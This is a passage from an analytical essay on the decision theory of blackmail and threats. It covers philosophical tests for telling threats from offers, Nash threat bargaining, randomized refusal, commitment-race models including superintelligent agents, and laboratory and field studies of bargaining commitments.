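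The gap weakens the claim that a refusal comes first. Once both programs are fixed, it may be a mathematical fact that he threatens if and only if she would pay, but that fact doesn't establish whose decision depends on whose. The direction is obvious when his program visibly runs hers, but often it isn't obvious. Suppose he ran her program last year, saw that it refused, and then replaced his own program with a single line that returns "don't threaten". That line doesn't refer to her program, even though he wrote it because her program refused.

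The same thing can happen with a threat. Another blackmailer may submit a program that always threatens because he predicted that his target would give in. If she looks only at the program, the threat is fixed and she should pay. If she also considers why he wrote it, her own policy comes before his program in logic, and she may have reason to refuse. There is no agreed theory of how far back she should look. Yudkowsky's cardboard raises this problem, and so does a blackmailer who turns himself into a fanatic.

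### Committing without looking

The April 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) tries to stop either side from coming first. As mentioned earlier, it proposes that each agent settle on a demand before looking at the other's. In effect, both submit fixed programs. To keep clashing demands from ending in disaster, it makes the punishment grow with the size of the overlap.

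In its example, two agents divide a pie and each commits to taking 51%. Each destroys whatever the other holds above 49%, then destroys another half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%. The extra punishment is meant to deter greed. Without it, an agent could demand 70% and still keep 49% if the other had asked for 51%, so it would lose nothing by demanding more.

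The losses stay small only if the demands add up to little more than the whole pie. Under the same rule, two agents who each demanded 60% would keep 20% each, and two who each demanded two-thirds would destroy the whole pie. The post relies on superintelligent agents being good at guessing what others will consider fair. That is plausible for dividing a pie but less so for a dispute with no obvious middle.

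Against outright threats, the post recommends a commitment never to give in and to do half as much harm in return. This would help the woman with the photographs a great deal if she had the means to retaliate. A blackmailer who would lose 50 from her retaliation, on top of his usual loss of 1, would leave her alone if he thought her more than about 28% likely to refuse. But she would then need to make both her refusal and her retaliation credible.

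The post's author soon became less confident, writing on 13 April that agents might accidentally imagine each other accurately while deciding what to commit to, and giving the plan a 75% chance of working. Three days later, the author made the more serious correction described earlier, about the exception for opponents who committed themselves before they could have known of it. In terms of the programs above, the exception turns a fixed refusal back into a program that adjusts to the blackmailer, so a threat made without knowing about the target comes first again.

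One reader had already offered a different reason to refuse an opponent that has made itself as unresponsive as a rock. On this view, the target's refusal punishes the earlier decision to become unresponsive, rather than the opponent as it is now. If most opponents this unresponsive began as calculating agents, targets who refuse all of them make that decision less profitable and therefore less common.

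The author thought this might be a better account than the original one, but her refusal can discourage the earlier decision only if whoever made it could take her refusal into account, and her opponents may be much too simple to simulate her. The author tentatively answered that even a complex mind may decide by simple procedures, some of which a simpler mind could imagine. A blackmailer might well foresee in this way that people resent threats and often refuse them. It is harder to believe that he could foresee a particular exception in one target's policy, and if he couldn't, her decision about that exception isn't logically prior to his threat.

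## Telling a threat from a hard bargain

An agent who refuses every proposal she dislikes will miss a lot of good deals, but if she accepts anything better than a fight, she will attract extortionists. The usual advice is to refuse threats and accept trades, which requires her to tell them apart. She can't do that by their wording, because in both cases somebody proposes to do one thing if she complies and another if she doesn't. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* notes, "your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug.

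### Harm compared with a baseline

The philosopher Robert Nozick started most of the modern discussion with a 1969 essay. Roughly, on his account, a man coerces a woman if he wants to keep her from doing something and credibly tells her he will make doing it worse for her than not doing it, and she holds back partly for that reason. Coercion therefore occurs only if the target complies, so the full definition can't help a target who is still deciding whether to give in.

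His test for telling threats from offers is more useful to her. It compares the proposed outcome she likes less with the "normal or natural or expected course of events". A passer-by who keeps her purse can normally expect to walk on unharmed, so the robber is threatening her. A customer who doesn't pay for a holiday normally gets no holiday, so the travel agent is making an offer.

Nozick himself raised a difficult case, in which a slave owner who regularly beats a slave proposes one day to spare him if he performs some task. This is an offer compared with what the slave expects, but a threat compared with how people ought to treat each other. Nozick answered that when the two baselines conflict, we should use the one the recipient prefers. The expected course of events can also make an offer look like a threat. *Coercion* (2026), a university ethics handout, gives Harry Frankfurt's example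 of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than before, but he is only making them a poorer offer.

Another philosopher, David Zimmerman, suggested comparing the proposal with what the recipient would face without the proposer's interference. In his example, an employer offers a destitute islander a pittance while preventing anyone from building a boat. Without the employer she could have left, so Zimmerman counts the offer as coercive. This baseline also handles the case of the slave owner, but it fails in a case from the discussion under Nesov's *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* (2010). A man says he will pull a drowning child out of a pond only if a bystander pays him $1,000. The child would have drowned if he had not come along, so by Zimmerman's standard he has made an offer, though most people would call it extortion.

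One of Nesov's readers proposed asking what the man would have done if he had thought the bystander couldn't respond to incentives. A decent man would have saved the child for free, so his demand is blackmail, while a man who didn't care about children would have walked past, so his demand is an offer to sell a service. The reader immediately saw that anyone who expected to bargain with people using this test would gain by becoming cruel, because his threats would then pass for offers.

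### Acts done only to gain compliance

Schelling thought that someone who makes a threat has no incentive to carry it out, which suggests asking whether he would still do the harmful thing if it couldn't influence anybody. A bank that repossesses a house recovers some of its money, so it would do so even if the prospect never made any borrower pay. A borrower who refuses to pay because she sees the bank's letter as blackmail will lose her house without discouraging any banks. A man who demands money to keep photographs private gains nothing by publishing them except through his target's fear of it, so he is making a threat. This test fits the purpose of refusing to give in, because refusal can only discourage people who act in order to get a response.

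But the house buyer from the earlier example would also be making a threat, since his only reason for saying he will walk away is to get a lower price. An agent who refused to deal with people like him could hardly buy or sell anything.

The test can also miss a threat. Another of Nesov's readers imagined a man who enjoys blowing up cars and demands $10,000 to leave one alone. He would happily blow it up anyway, so he passes the test, although the owner would surely call it blackmail. It may be right to classify him this way when deciding what to do, because refusing would lose her the car and deter nobody. But doing so gives other people a reason to develop the same preference.

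According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Grant Lamond locates the wrong in proposing to do something "because it is unwelcome to the recipient". The man who enjoys explosions meets this test only if the owner's distress is part of his reason. The test also seems to cover the nineteenth-century railway companies that one of Nesov's readers recalled, which fitted third-class carriages with deliberately uncomfortable benches to sell more second-class tickets. People resent this, but a third-class passenger still prefers the journey to staying at home and would gain little by treating the railway as an extortionist.

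### Departure from a norm

The drowning child case suggests that the baseline should be what people *ought* to do. Alan Wertheimer developed this view in a 1987 book. He counts a proposal as a threat if its maker would leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be, which often means violating her rights. The threat coerces her only if she also has no reasonable choice but to give in. This account gives the expected answers about the slave owner, the merchant and the man by the pond.

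A test based on the target's rights has more trouble with ordinary blackmail. Suppose the photographs are genuine and the blackmailer has every right to give them to a newspaper. Publication would violate none of the target's rights, so by this test the blackmailer is merely offering to sell his silence. We could answer that he has no right to demand money for it, but that answer relies on the norm against blackmail, and the test hasn't explained which demands are blackmail.

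The parties may also disagree about the norm. When firefighters strike, city hall and the union each accuse the other of endangering the public. Zimmerman's *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981) raises a similar objection to treating coercion as an essentially moral idea. On that view, people would have to decide who was in the right before they could say whether anyone had been coerced, and by then the answer would matter little. Such disagreement could be dangerous in bargaining, since each side may see the other as the extortionist and refuse on principle.

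### Whom the target wants to attract

Nesov suspected that "blackmail" might not be a real category in decision theory. A person might call a demand blackmail only after she has already concluded, by some process she doesn't understand, that she shouldn't cooperate. The advice to refuse blackmail would then leave the difficult part, deciding when to refuse, to her intuition.

Some replies were less pessimistic. If she pays a blackmailer, people have a reason to dig up dirt on her, whereas if she buys from a trader, they have a reason to stock the things she wants. One reader summarized this by saying that she wants the trader to pick her and the blackmailer to pick somebody else.

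This is probably the most useful test for someone choosing a policy, because she can tell the cases apart without examining anyone's motives or rights. A target who would pay loses 10 when the blackmailer picks her and nothing when he doesn't. A responder who gets $1 out of $10 is $1 better off than if the proposer had picked someone else. But the test still uses being left alone as a baseline, and it gives a bad answer about the slave, who would rather receive the owner's proposal than his usual beating. It also doesn't settle how poor a deal the responder should accept, since she would much rather have $5.

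### Nash's model of threats

The mathematician John Nash treated threats as an ordinary part of bargaining. His *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) assumes two highly rational people who have equal bargaining skill and full knowledge of each other's preferences. If they fail to agree, they get payoffs *d*₁ and *d*₂. The Nash solution is the pair of payoffs, *u*₁ and *u*₂, that maximises (*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂) among the pairs they can reach and both prefer to disagreement.

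Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended the theory to players who choose their own disagreement point. Each player first picks a threat, which he must carry out if they don't agree. Carrying out both threats gives the players payoffs of *d*₁ and *d*₂. After learning each other's threats, the players state their demands. They get what they demanded if the demands are compatible, and otherwise they carry out their threats.

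When the players can pay each other in money that both value equally, the solution gives each his disagreement payoff plus half the gain from agreeing. A threat that would cost its maker $1 and the other player $3 therefore shifts $1 from the other player to its maker, who never has to carry it out.

In the blackmail game, suppose the two sides can agree on any payment and the blackmailer values it at twice what it costs the target. If he couldn't threaten her, disagreement would leave both with 0 and she would pay nothing. If he binds himself to publish, disagreement gives her −100 and him −1. The product of their gains from agreeing on a payment *x* is then (100 − *x*)(2*x* + 1), which is greatest when *x* is 49.75. If she could bind herself to retaliate in a way that lowered his disagreement payoff by another 50 without lowering hers, the payment would fall to 37.25.

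The model works only if players cannot abandon their threats when talks fail. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) apply similar reasoning to indefinitely repeated games in which players can sign contracts. They find enforcement much less of a problem there than in Nash's single encounter. This helps explain how two long-standing rivals could make such threats, but it is less useful for explaining how a blackmailer who writes only once could do so.

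### Keeping threats out of the bargain

If everyone divides gains this way, everyone has a reason to invent new ways of hurting others. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* (Diffractor, 2022) gives the example of a player who acquires an option that he is indifferent to but that his opponent would pay $1,000 to avoid. If they value money equally, he can now collect $500 for not using it.

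This way of dividing gains assumes that a player never does worse by having more options, and Diffractor traces the problem to that assumption. Chicken is a counterexample. A driver whose car was built without a steering wheel can only go straight, so a sensible opponent swerves. If somebody installs one, the opponent can demand that she sometimes swerve.

The proposed remedy is to require each side's fallback to be its best reply to the other's fallback if negotiations fail. The blackmailer would lose 1 by publishing and nothing by dropping the matter, so his fallback is to drop it, and the target owes him nothing. The man who enjoys blowing up cars could still collect, because blowing up the car is his best fallback.

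Diffractor is dissatisfied with this remedy, partly because a game may have several equilibria and nobody has a principled way of choosing one as the fallback. In Chicken, each driver would pick the equilibrium in which the other swerves. A reader objected that an updateless agent chooses whichever policy does best overall, so it may well choose a ruinous fallback if that improves the bargain. Players would also have a reason to change their own preferences beforehand, so that a harsher fallback becomes their genuine best reply.

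### Accepting with a fixed probability

In Yudkowsky's approach to the ultimatum game, the responder accepts an unfair offer with some probability instead of applying a yes-or-no test. Suppose a fair split of $10 is $5 each, and the proposer demands $6. The responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer then averages slightly less than $5, so he would have done better to ask for $5.

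In general, let *F* be what the demander would get from a fair outcome, *D* what he gets if she gives in, and *N* what he gets if she refuses. She should give in with a probability just below (*F* − *N*)/(*D* − *N*). The table shows the results of this rule in the ultimatum game, ignoring the tiny reduction in probability that makes an unfair demand strictly worse for him.

| Proposer demands | Responder accepts | Proposer's average | Responder's average | Average loss to the pair |
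|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | always | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0.00 |
| $6 | 5/6 of the time | $5.00 | $3.33 | $1.67 |
| $8 | 5/8 of the time | $5.00 | $1.25 | $3.75 |
| $9 | 5/9 of the time | $5.00 | $0.56 | $4.44 |

Compared with a fair split, the whole loss falls on the responder. But she still gets $3.33 on average, whereas she would get nothing by rejecting every demand above $5. She could also discourage greed by accepting with a probability equal to the share she was offered. But she would then accept a $6 demand only 40% of the time, and the pair would lose $6 on average instead of $1.67.

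In the blackmail game, the fair outcome is presumably that he leaves her alone, so *F* is 0, *D* is 20 and *N* is −1. She should pay slightly less than one time in 21, which matches the 20/21 threshold for a credible refusal. If he threatens her anyway, she loses about 95.7 on average, only slightly less than the 100 she would lose by always refusing.

She also has to know his payoffs and choose a value for *F*, which brings back the argument over baselines. A blackmailer might say that his silence is a service and that 5 is a reasonable fee for it. That would be worth 10 to him, and if she accepted his view, she would pay the full demand of 10 slightly more than half the time.

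### When standards of fairness differ

Two people who want to be fair may still disagree about what is fair. Suppose Ann and Ben get nothing unless they agree. Ann can gain any amount *x* up to 12, and Ben any amount *y* up to 12 − 0.5*x*.

Ann uses the Nash solution. The product *x*(12 − 0.5*x*) keeps rising until *x* reaches 12, so she thinks she should get 12 and Ben 6. Ben uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Each could get at most 12, so their gains should be equal, and the largest equal gains they can reach are 8 and 8. If Ann insists on 12 and Ben on 8, they can't both have what they want, because Ben can have at most 6 if she gets 12.

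They can't settle this by simply splitting their utilities evenly, because the units of utility are arbitrary. Ann's numbers would describe the same preferences if they were all multiplied by ten. Both solutions avoid this problem because they don't depend on the units.

Each has a respectable defence. Suppose Ben could at first get at most 8, and that as Ann's gain rose from 8 to 12, the most he could get fell steadily from 8 to 0. The Nash solution would give them 8 each. If his prospects then improved to those in the original example, he could get at least as much as before at every level of Ann's gain, but the Nash solution would cut his share from 8 to 6. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would raise it from 6 to 8.

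Ann could reply with her own example, which changes the original situation only by ruling out any gain above 8 for her. The division of 8 each is still available, and neither side's position at that point has changed. But the most she could get is now lower, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves to 6 for her and 9 for Ben. The Nash solution never changes when someone removes options it hadn't selected.

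If both use randomised refusal, the result depends on who makes the demand. When Ann demands 12, Ben thinks she deserves 8, so he accepts just under two-thirds of the time. On average, she gets 8 and he gets 4. When Ben demands 8, Ann thinks he deserves 6, so she accepts just under three-quarters of the time and each averages 6. Both think they are resisting exploitation, and their refusals waste a quarter to a third of what they could have had together.

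Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013) had earlier suggested a way to compromise without a lottery. An agent may accept an unfair deal as long as the other side also does worse than under the fair one. For example, if she thinks 12 each is fair, she should reject a deal that gives her 9 and the other side 14, but she can accept one that gives her 10 and the other side 11, because the other side hasn't profited from its different idea of fairness. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) develops this formally by giving each player a set of outcomes in which they don't feel exploited.

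A reader suggested that each side should get what the other thinks it deserves. Ann would get 8 and Ben 6, which is at least as good for both as either lottery. But Ann's opinion would then affect only Ben's payoff, so she could threaten to decide that he deserved 3 unless he took a more generous view of her share. She would lose nothing by carrying out the threat. Yudkowsky's version discourages this by making each side lose a little more as its idea of fairness becomes more self-serving.

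Both sides still have to take part. DiGiovanni points out that, as with safe Pareto improvements, one side may decline because it fears the other will demand more once conflict would do less damage.

### Demanders who don't adjust

Randomised refusal works by making greedy demands unprofitable, so it cannot deter a proposer who would demand $6 whatever the responder did. Against him, she averages $3.33 when she could have had $4 by always accepting. Similarly, a driver gains nothing by refusing to swerve for a boulder in the road.

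Yudkowsky's defenders would say that a driver should swerve for a boulder that fell by itself, but not for one that somebody pushed in front of her because he expected her to swerve. Similarly, if a company sends a negotiator who cannot make concessions, the company still benefits when the other party gives in, so that party should respond to the company's incentives and ignore the negotiator's. This is a good answer when the party facing the demand can see who benefits. When the person making the demand has made himself rigid, she has the same difficulty as a blackmail target trying to tell someone who became a fanatic from someone who always was one.

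If she can't tell the two apart, she has to treat them alike, and how much she loses by doing so depends heavily on the game. Suppose some proposers demand $6 regardless of how she responds, and the rest demand whatever pays them best. If she always accepted demands of $6 and resisted anything higher, they would all demand $6 and she would get $4 each time. Under the 5/6 rule, she gets $5 from those who adjust and $3.33 from those who don't, so the rule is better as long as more than 40% of proposers adjust.

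For a blackmail target, the rule beats always paying only if fewer than about 10.4% of blackmailers are rigid. The threshold for a flat refusal is 10%, so randomising barely helps her. If a failed threat cost the blackmailer 20 instead of 1, the target could pay almost half the time without making blackmail profitable. Her average loss to a rigid blackmailer would then fall to about 55, and the rule would beat always paying if fewer than about 18% were rigid.

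## What happens when both sides can bind themselves

Schelling describes two letter-writers who each sign a binding offer before reading the other's, and so can end up with no deal. He didn't calculate how often sensible people would take that risk. Economists have modelled the problem since 1982, and some have tested it on students playing for money.

Nearly all of this work is about two people dividing a gain that neither gets unless they agree. In the theoretical examples below, they divide a pie worth 100 and get nothing if they don't agree.

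### Demanding before knowing the cost of retreat

In the first formal model, which the economist Vincent Crawford published in 1982, two bargainers announce their demands simultaneously. If the demands total no more than the amount available, the bargainers divide it. If not, each privately learns how large a penalty it would suffer for backing down, then either sticks to its demand or accepts what the other's demand leaves. If both stick, they get nothing.

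*Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) gives an example from India, where the campaigner Anna Hazare and the government made incompatible demands about an anti-corruption bill. Neither could be sure beforehand whose side the public would take. Hazare's movement drew enormous support, so he would have lost a great deal of credibility by giving in. The government had less to lose, and it backed down.

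Dutta also simplifies Crawford's model. With probability *q*, a bargainer faces a penalty for backing down that is larger than the whole pie, and otherwise there is no penalty. If *q* is 0.3, there is an equilibrium in which both demand 65 out of 100. Anyone who can back down without a penalty does so, and anyone who can't sticks to the demand. In 9% of cases neither can back down, and they lose the pie. Each gets 45.5 on average, although they could have had 50 each by asking for half.

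They don't ask for half because each would be tempted to ask for more. This is easiest to see if both costs become public once the demands are in. Suppose he asks for 50 and she asks for 90. In 21% of cases she can't retreat and he can, so she gets 90 instead of 50, which adds 8.4 to her average. In 9% of cases neither can retreat and she loses her 50, which subtracts 4.5 from it. In all other cases she can retreat and still get at least 50. Dutta proves that when *q* is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement, whether the costs become public or stay private.

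A higher *q* can make things much worse. If *q* is 0.9, in one equilibrium both sides ask for 95 and lose the pie 81% of the time. Neither gains by giving way in advance, because a one-in-ten chance of 95 is worth more than the 5 left by the other's demand.

### Claiming the whole pie

Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007), in a working paper published in final form a year later, found that two negotiators could fail to agree even without private information, when both knew the size of the pie and knew each other to be rational.

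In the model, each negotiator can wait or pay a small cost, say 1, to commit irrevocably to a demand. If only one commits, the other gets whatever is left. If both wait, we assume they split the pie equally. If both commit and their demands add up to more than the pie, each gets nothing and still pays the cost.

The argument uses iterated dominance. This means eliminating every choice that does worse than some alternative no matter what the other side does, then repeating the process with the remaining choices.

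Committing to a demand of 50 or less is the first strategy to be ruled out, because a bargainer always does better by waiting. If the other side also waits, she gets 50 without the cost of committing. If the other side has committed, she gets at least as much by waiting and taking what is left, and she still saves that cost.

That leaves only commitments above 50, and any two of those clash, so a moderate commitment no longer avoids any conflict. Committing to 70 instead of 100 gives away 30 whenever the other side waits, and does equally badly if the other side has committed too. A plan to commit to 100 nearly always, and otherwise wait, beats committing to 70 in both cases. It does better even against a committed opponent because waiting saves the cost of committing. Each side is left with two choices, committing to 100 or waiting.

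| Her payoff, his payoff | He waits | He claims 100 |
|---|---|---|
| She waits | 50, 50 | 0, 99 |
| She claims 100 | 99, 0 | −1, −1 |

This is again a game of Chicken. In one equilibrium she takes everything, and in another he does. In the third, each claims everything 98% of the time, so they clash in about 96% of cases and receive an average payoff of 1 each. Lowering the cost of commitment makes this worse, since at half the cost each would claim everything 99% of the time. Ellingsen and Miettinen conclude that the only alternative to costly conflict is for one side to have authority over the other.

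Commitments can also fail. In *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, Miettinen and Vanberg (2023) imagine a government that bases its position in climate talks on its country's emissions per head. If new research shows that those emissions are much higher than anyone thought, the government loses its justification and is free to concede.

Suppose each side's attempt to commit succeeds independently with probability *q*, and a side whose attempt fails is in the same position as one that waited. The same argument as before rules out every demand short of the whole pie. If *q* is 0.8, the average payoffs are as follows.

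| Her payoff, his payoff | He waits | He claims 100 |
|---|---|---|
| She waits | 50, 50 | 10, 89 |
| She claims 100 | 89, 10 | 17, 17 |

Each side now does better by claiming everything, whatever the other does. When his commitment was certain to succeed, claiming everything only cost her the fee. Now his attempt fails one time in five, and when it does, her claim can win the whole pie. Both therefore try to commit, and with probability *q*², or 64%, both succeed and end in conflict. Each gets 17 on average, compared with 50 if neither had tried.

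A less reliable device does less harm. If *q* were 0.5, the two sides would clash only a quarter of the time. A device that almost never fails restores the earlier game, because at a *q* of 0.99, trying to commit against someone who claims everything gains about 0.5 on average, less than the cost of 1.

The key finding in Miettinen's survey of this literature, *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information* (2022), is that costly commitments that may fail can make waste unavoidable. Dutta points out that this result assumes a commitment is as likely to hold when it claims the whole pie as when it claims slightly over half. In Crawford's model, by contrast, people decide whether to back down after seeing the demands.

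### When a bigger retreat costs more

A union leader who promised his members a 10% rise loses more face by accepting 2% than by accepting 9%. Abhinay Muthoo built a model around such losses in 1996. According to Dutta's *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency* (2012), both sides in the model know from the start how much each would lose by backing down, and the loss grows with the size of the concession. The bargainers always agree, and each gets a larger share the more steeply their own loss rises.

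Dutta gets a similar result from a simpler game. If the two sides make incompatible demands, each either sticks to its own demand or accepts the other's offer. A side that accepts also loses a fixed amount for every unit it concedes.

Suppose backing down costs each side 1 per unit conceded. He asks for 80, expecting her to ask for 20. She asks for 45 instead, so their demands exceed the pie of 100 by 25. If she backed down, she would get 20 minus the cost of 25, so she would rather have no deal. If he backs down, he gets 55 minus the cost of 25, which leaves him with 30, so he backs down. His high demand helped her because it left her too little to make backing down worthwhile.

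With these costs, each side gets between a third and two-thirds of the pie in equilibrium. If his cost is 2 per unit and hers is 1, he gets between 50 and 75 percent. At costs of 20 and 10, he gets between about 65 and 68 percent, and his share approaches two-thirds as both costs grow in the same proportion. They always agree, because someone who expected to back down would do better to ask for less at the start and avoid the cost.

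This result partly depends on both sides knowing the costs. But Dutta's 2011 paper also has a version in which they make their demands before learning the cost of retreat, which could be anything from nothing to more than the whole pie is worth. They then learn it almost exactly. If both face the same cost and don't randomise their demands, they still never disagree. When two demands clash and one is clearly higher, whoever made the higher one has to back down, so each side wants to ask for slightly less than the other.

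*Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) models bargainers who can make new demands in another round if both refuse to concede. They agree immediately if they know each other well enough to abandon any plan that both would rather replace. Other equilibria involve delay, with extreme demands that soften over time.

How long a commitment lasts also matters. In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015), the two sides take turns making proposals, and their commitments lapse after each round. The proposer sees the other side's commitment before making an offer, so he can offer exactly that amount and has no reason to pay for a commitment of his own. The responder can therefore commit to everything except what the proposer would get by waiting for the next round. They agree immediately, and the responder gets the advantage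 that usually belongs to the proposer. This advantage is small when bargaining could run for many rounds. If a delay of one round shrinks the pie's value by 10%, the responder gets about 53% of the pie.

Miettinen and Vanberg extend the analysis to groups. When every member has to consent, there is always an equilibrium in which aggressive commitments cause delay. When the group can proceed even if one member refuses, no such equilibrium exists, because a member who demands too much gets left out. A blackmailer who has singled out one woman can't exploit this kind of competition, and she can't buy his silence from anybody else.

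### Passing for a stubborn person

People can also gain by pretending to be committed. In a model that Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul published in 2000, there is a small chance that either bargainer is obstinate and will always insist on a particular share. This gives ordinary bargainers a reason to make the same demand and act obstinate. If both do this, each waits for the other to give up, and the longer they wait, the more likely each thinks it is that the other really is obstinate. They agree when one of them concedes, but the delay has wasted some of what they were bargaining over. According to Dutta, later work by Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel showed that such pretence may achieve nothing if the bargainers have good alternatives to a deal. A blackmail target can't walk away to a better offer, so a blackmailer who poses as a fanatic has more to gain from her doubts about whether he is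 pretending.

### An experiment with twelve euros

Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, had 288 students in Jena, Germany, bargain in pairs over €12. A proposer offered the responder a whole number of euros, and the responder set the smallest amount she would accept. If the offer was below that amount, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing, so an agreement was worth €10 more to the pair than an impasse. Each student kept the same role for 16 rounds and had a new partner in each.

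A third of the students played an ordinary ultimatum game, in which the proposer didn't see the responder's minimum before making an offer. Another third played a version in which he saw it, and the responder could raise it afterwards but not lower it. In the remaining sessions both sides could commit. Each secretly chose a minimum share for themselves, both saw the results, and then the proposer made his offer.

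If everyone cares only about money, the proposer should take the whole €12 in the ultimatum game. A responder who can commit should demand €10, since that leaves the proposer with the €2 he would get without a deal. Letting the proposer commit as well should change nothing because, as Miettinen and Perea argue, he does at least as well by waiting to see her commitment and offering exactly that. This last prediction is less secure than the others, because if the proposer is certain what the responder will do, any two commitments that add up to exactly €12 and leave him at least €2 are in equilibrium.

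No responder committed to €10. The estimated average commitment was about €6.4, which is slightly high because the statistical method treats a choice of €6 as lying between €6 and €7. When only responders could commit, about 80% of experienced players' commitments were for €5 or €6. When both sides could commit, almost everyone in either role had settled on €5 or €6 by the end. In the ultimatum game, by contrast, about 80% of experienced proposers asked for more than €6.

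The table compares the predicted payoffs with estimates for the final round. (The estimates come from separate statistical models for each role, so they can add up to slightly more than €12.)

| Game | Predicted: proposer, responder | Final round: proposer, responder |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum | €12, €0 | €5.9, €3.6 |
| Only the responder can commit | €2, €10 | €5.7, €5.9 |
| Both can commit | €2, €10 | €6.1, €6.0 |

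The power to commit helped responders considerably and hardly hurt proposers, because more pairs reached a deal. In the ultimatum game, the agreement rate was about the same at the end as at the beginning. It rose by about 1.1 percentage points per round when only responders could commit and by about 1.8 when both could. By the final round, it was 21 points higher than in the ultimatum game when only responders could commit and 26 points higher when both could, with almost every pair reaching a deal.

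In Chlaß and Miettinen's study, proposers and responders seem to have earned about the same when only responders could commit. They write in their conclusion that responders earned more, but they found no significant difference when they compared payoffs over all 16 rounds.

These results are encouraging for anyone worried that the power to commit leads to disaster. But the students had 16 chances to learn what other people in the room considered reasonable, and a clash cost them only a few euros. In a commitment race, each side may have only one chance to commit, possibly before learning anything about the other.

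### Why responders held back

A dislike of unequal shares doesn't fully explain the responders' restraint. A responder who commits first is in nearly the same position as a proposer in the ultimatum game, so the same dislike should have restrained both, yet the proposers asked for more. Another theory is that people make mistakes, but make costly ones less often. This can account for the responders' caution, but it also implies that proposers should have committed to less than responders did when both could commit, and both chose half.

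Chlaß and Miettinen think people reacted to having their options restricted. In one version, someone who can no longer get an equal share becomes spiteful and counts every euro the other side gets as a loss of, say, two-thirds of a euro.

Suppose a responder commits to €7. If the proposer refuses, he gets €2 instead of €5, and she loses €7. Her loss is worth about €4.67 to him, which is more than the €3 he gives up, so he refuses. Now suppose an ultimatum proposer asks for €7 and offers €5. If the responder rejects the offer, she gives up €5, and he loses only €5 because he still gets €2. His loss is worth about €3.33 to her, which is less than she gives up, so she accepts. With this amount of spite, a proposer can take €8 in the ultimatum game, but a responder can't safely commit to more than €6.

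The unequal impasse payoffs therefore explain a lot of the difference. This explanation fits the results well, but Chlaß and Miettinen chose the two-thirds figure to illustrate their own data, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

They also suggest that people want both sides to have similar freedom of choice. In the ultimatum game, the proposer can choose among many offers, while the responder can only accept or reject the one she gets. A commitment narrows that gap. Questionnaires on moral reasoning gave this idea mixed support. Responders who thought more in terms of equal rights insisted on higher minimums, as expected. But proposers who thought this way also demanded more for themselves at first, and this changed only with experience.

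### Partial commitments and hired negotiators

The students in Jena couldn't break their commitments. In a 2024 experiment by Chen, Wang and Zong, which Chlaß and Miettinen describe, responders chose both a minimum offer and a penalty they would pay for accepting less. The proposer saw both numbers. If rejecting an offer pays nothing, a responder who asks for at least 6 but sets a penalty of 4 still does better to accept 5, because she keeps 1. Proposers conceded more when the penalty was high enough to rule this out. Even so, responders often chose penalties too low to bind them.

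Proposers could commit too. Responders made much the same commitments whether or not they had learned what the proposer had done, so the risk of a clash doesn't seem to have influenced them. In a separate experiment, Chlaß and Miettinen instead varied whether proposers could commit, and found a small effect. Responders committed to about €0.34 less when proposers could also commit.

In 2001 Chaim Fershtman and Uri Gneezy also tested Schelling's idea of sending an agent with limited authority. They ran ultimatum games in which players could send delegates whose incentives were visible to the other side. Sending a delegate helped whichever side did so. However, the two sides never had to decide simultaneously, so they didn't risk both sending inflexible delegates.

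Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer published a laboratory study of reputational bargaining in 2015. It builds on the idea that even a small chance of meeting a stubborn bargainer lets others appear committed.

### Pledges to pay at once

Outside the laboratory, *Buyer Commitment in Bilateral Bargaining* (Kuno, 2026) studied 12,451 used iPhones listed in 2020 and 2021 on Mercari, Japan's largest online marketplace where individuals sell second-hand goods to each other. Buyers haggled in the public comments. When a seller agreed to a lower price, the buyer was not obliged to buy, and in 37% of cases the buyer didn't.

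In about 41% of offers, the buyer promised to pay immediately. For any given discount, sellers were 26.8 percentage points more likely to accept an offer with this promise. Kuno's estimates imply that when buyers asked for 10% off, sellers accepted about 61% of offers with the promise and 35% of those without it. Buyers who had made the promise were less likely to walk away afterwards, but only by 8.9 points. At a 10% discount, about 36% of them still walked away, compared with 44% of the others.

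Sellers therefore gave a lot of weight to a promise that many buyers broke. The promise also may not have caused the difference in behaviour, since the keenest buyers were probably the most willing to make it. Kuno's model similarly assumes that buyers who value the phone more are more willing to stop looking elsewhere.

Kuno also used the model to estimate what would happen if no buyer could look elsewhere while haggling. Sellers would gain from the extra reliability and raise their list prices. Total welfare would rise by about 138 yen per listing, but buyers would be worse off. A promise that can help one buyer when others don't make it may hurt buyers as a group if everyone has to make it.

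These buyers promised to complete a deal, whereas a blackmail target needs to convince the blackmailer that she will refuse one. The study shows that people respond to signs of commitment that are easy to give and unreliable, but not whether a blackmailer would respond to a similar sign from his target.

### From dividing a pie to blackmail

In the laboratory games, players who refuse a deal pass up a gain, and they have an obvious fair division to fall back on. Neither is true of blackmail, so records of ransom payments reflect a target's decision more closely than any of these experiments do.

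The spite that restrained the responders in Jena would do little to protect a blackmail target. Suppose she counts each euro the blackmailer gains as a loss of two-thirds of a euro to herself, and treat the payoffs in the game with the photographs as euros. Refusing to pay would leave her 90 worse off than paying and him 21 worse off, and his loss is worth only 14 to her. She therefore pays, although she would reject a low offer in an ultimatum game. So even solid evidence that people reject unfair splits is only weak evidence that they would refuse extortion.

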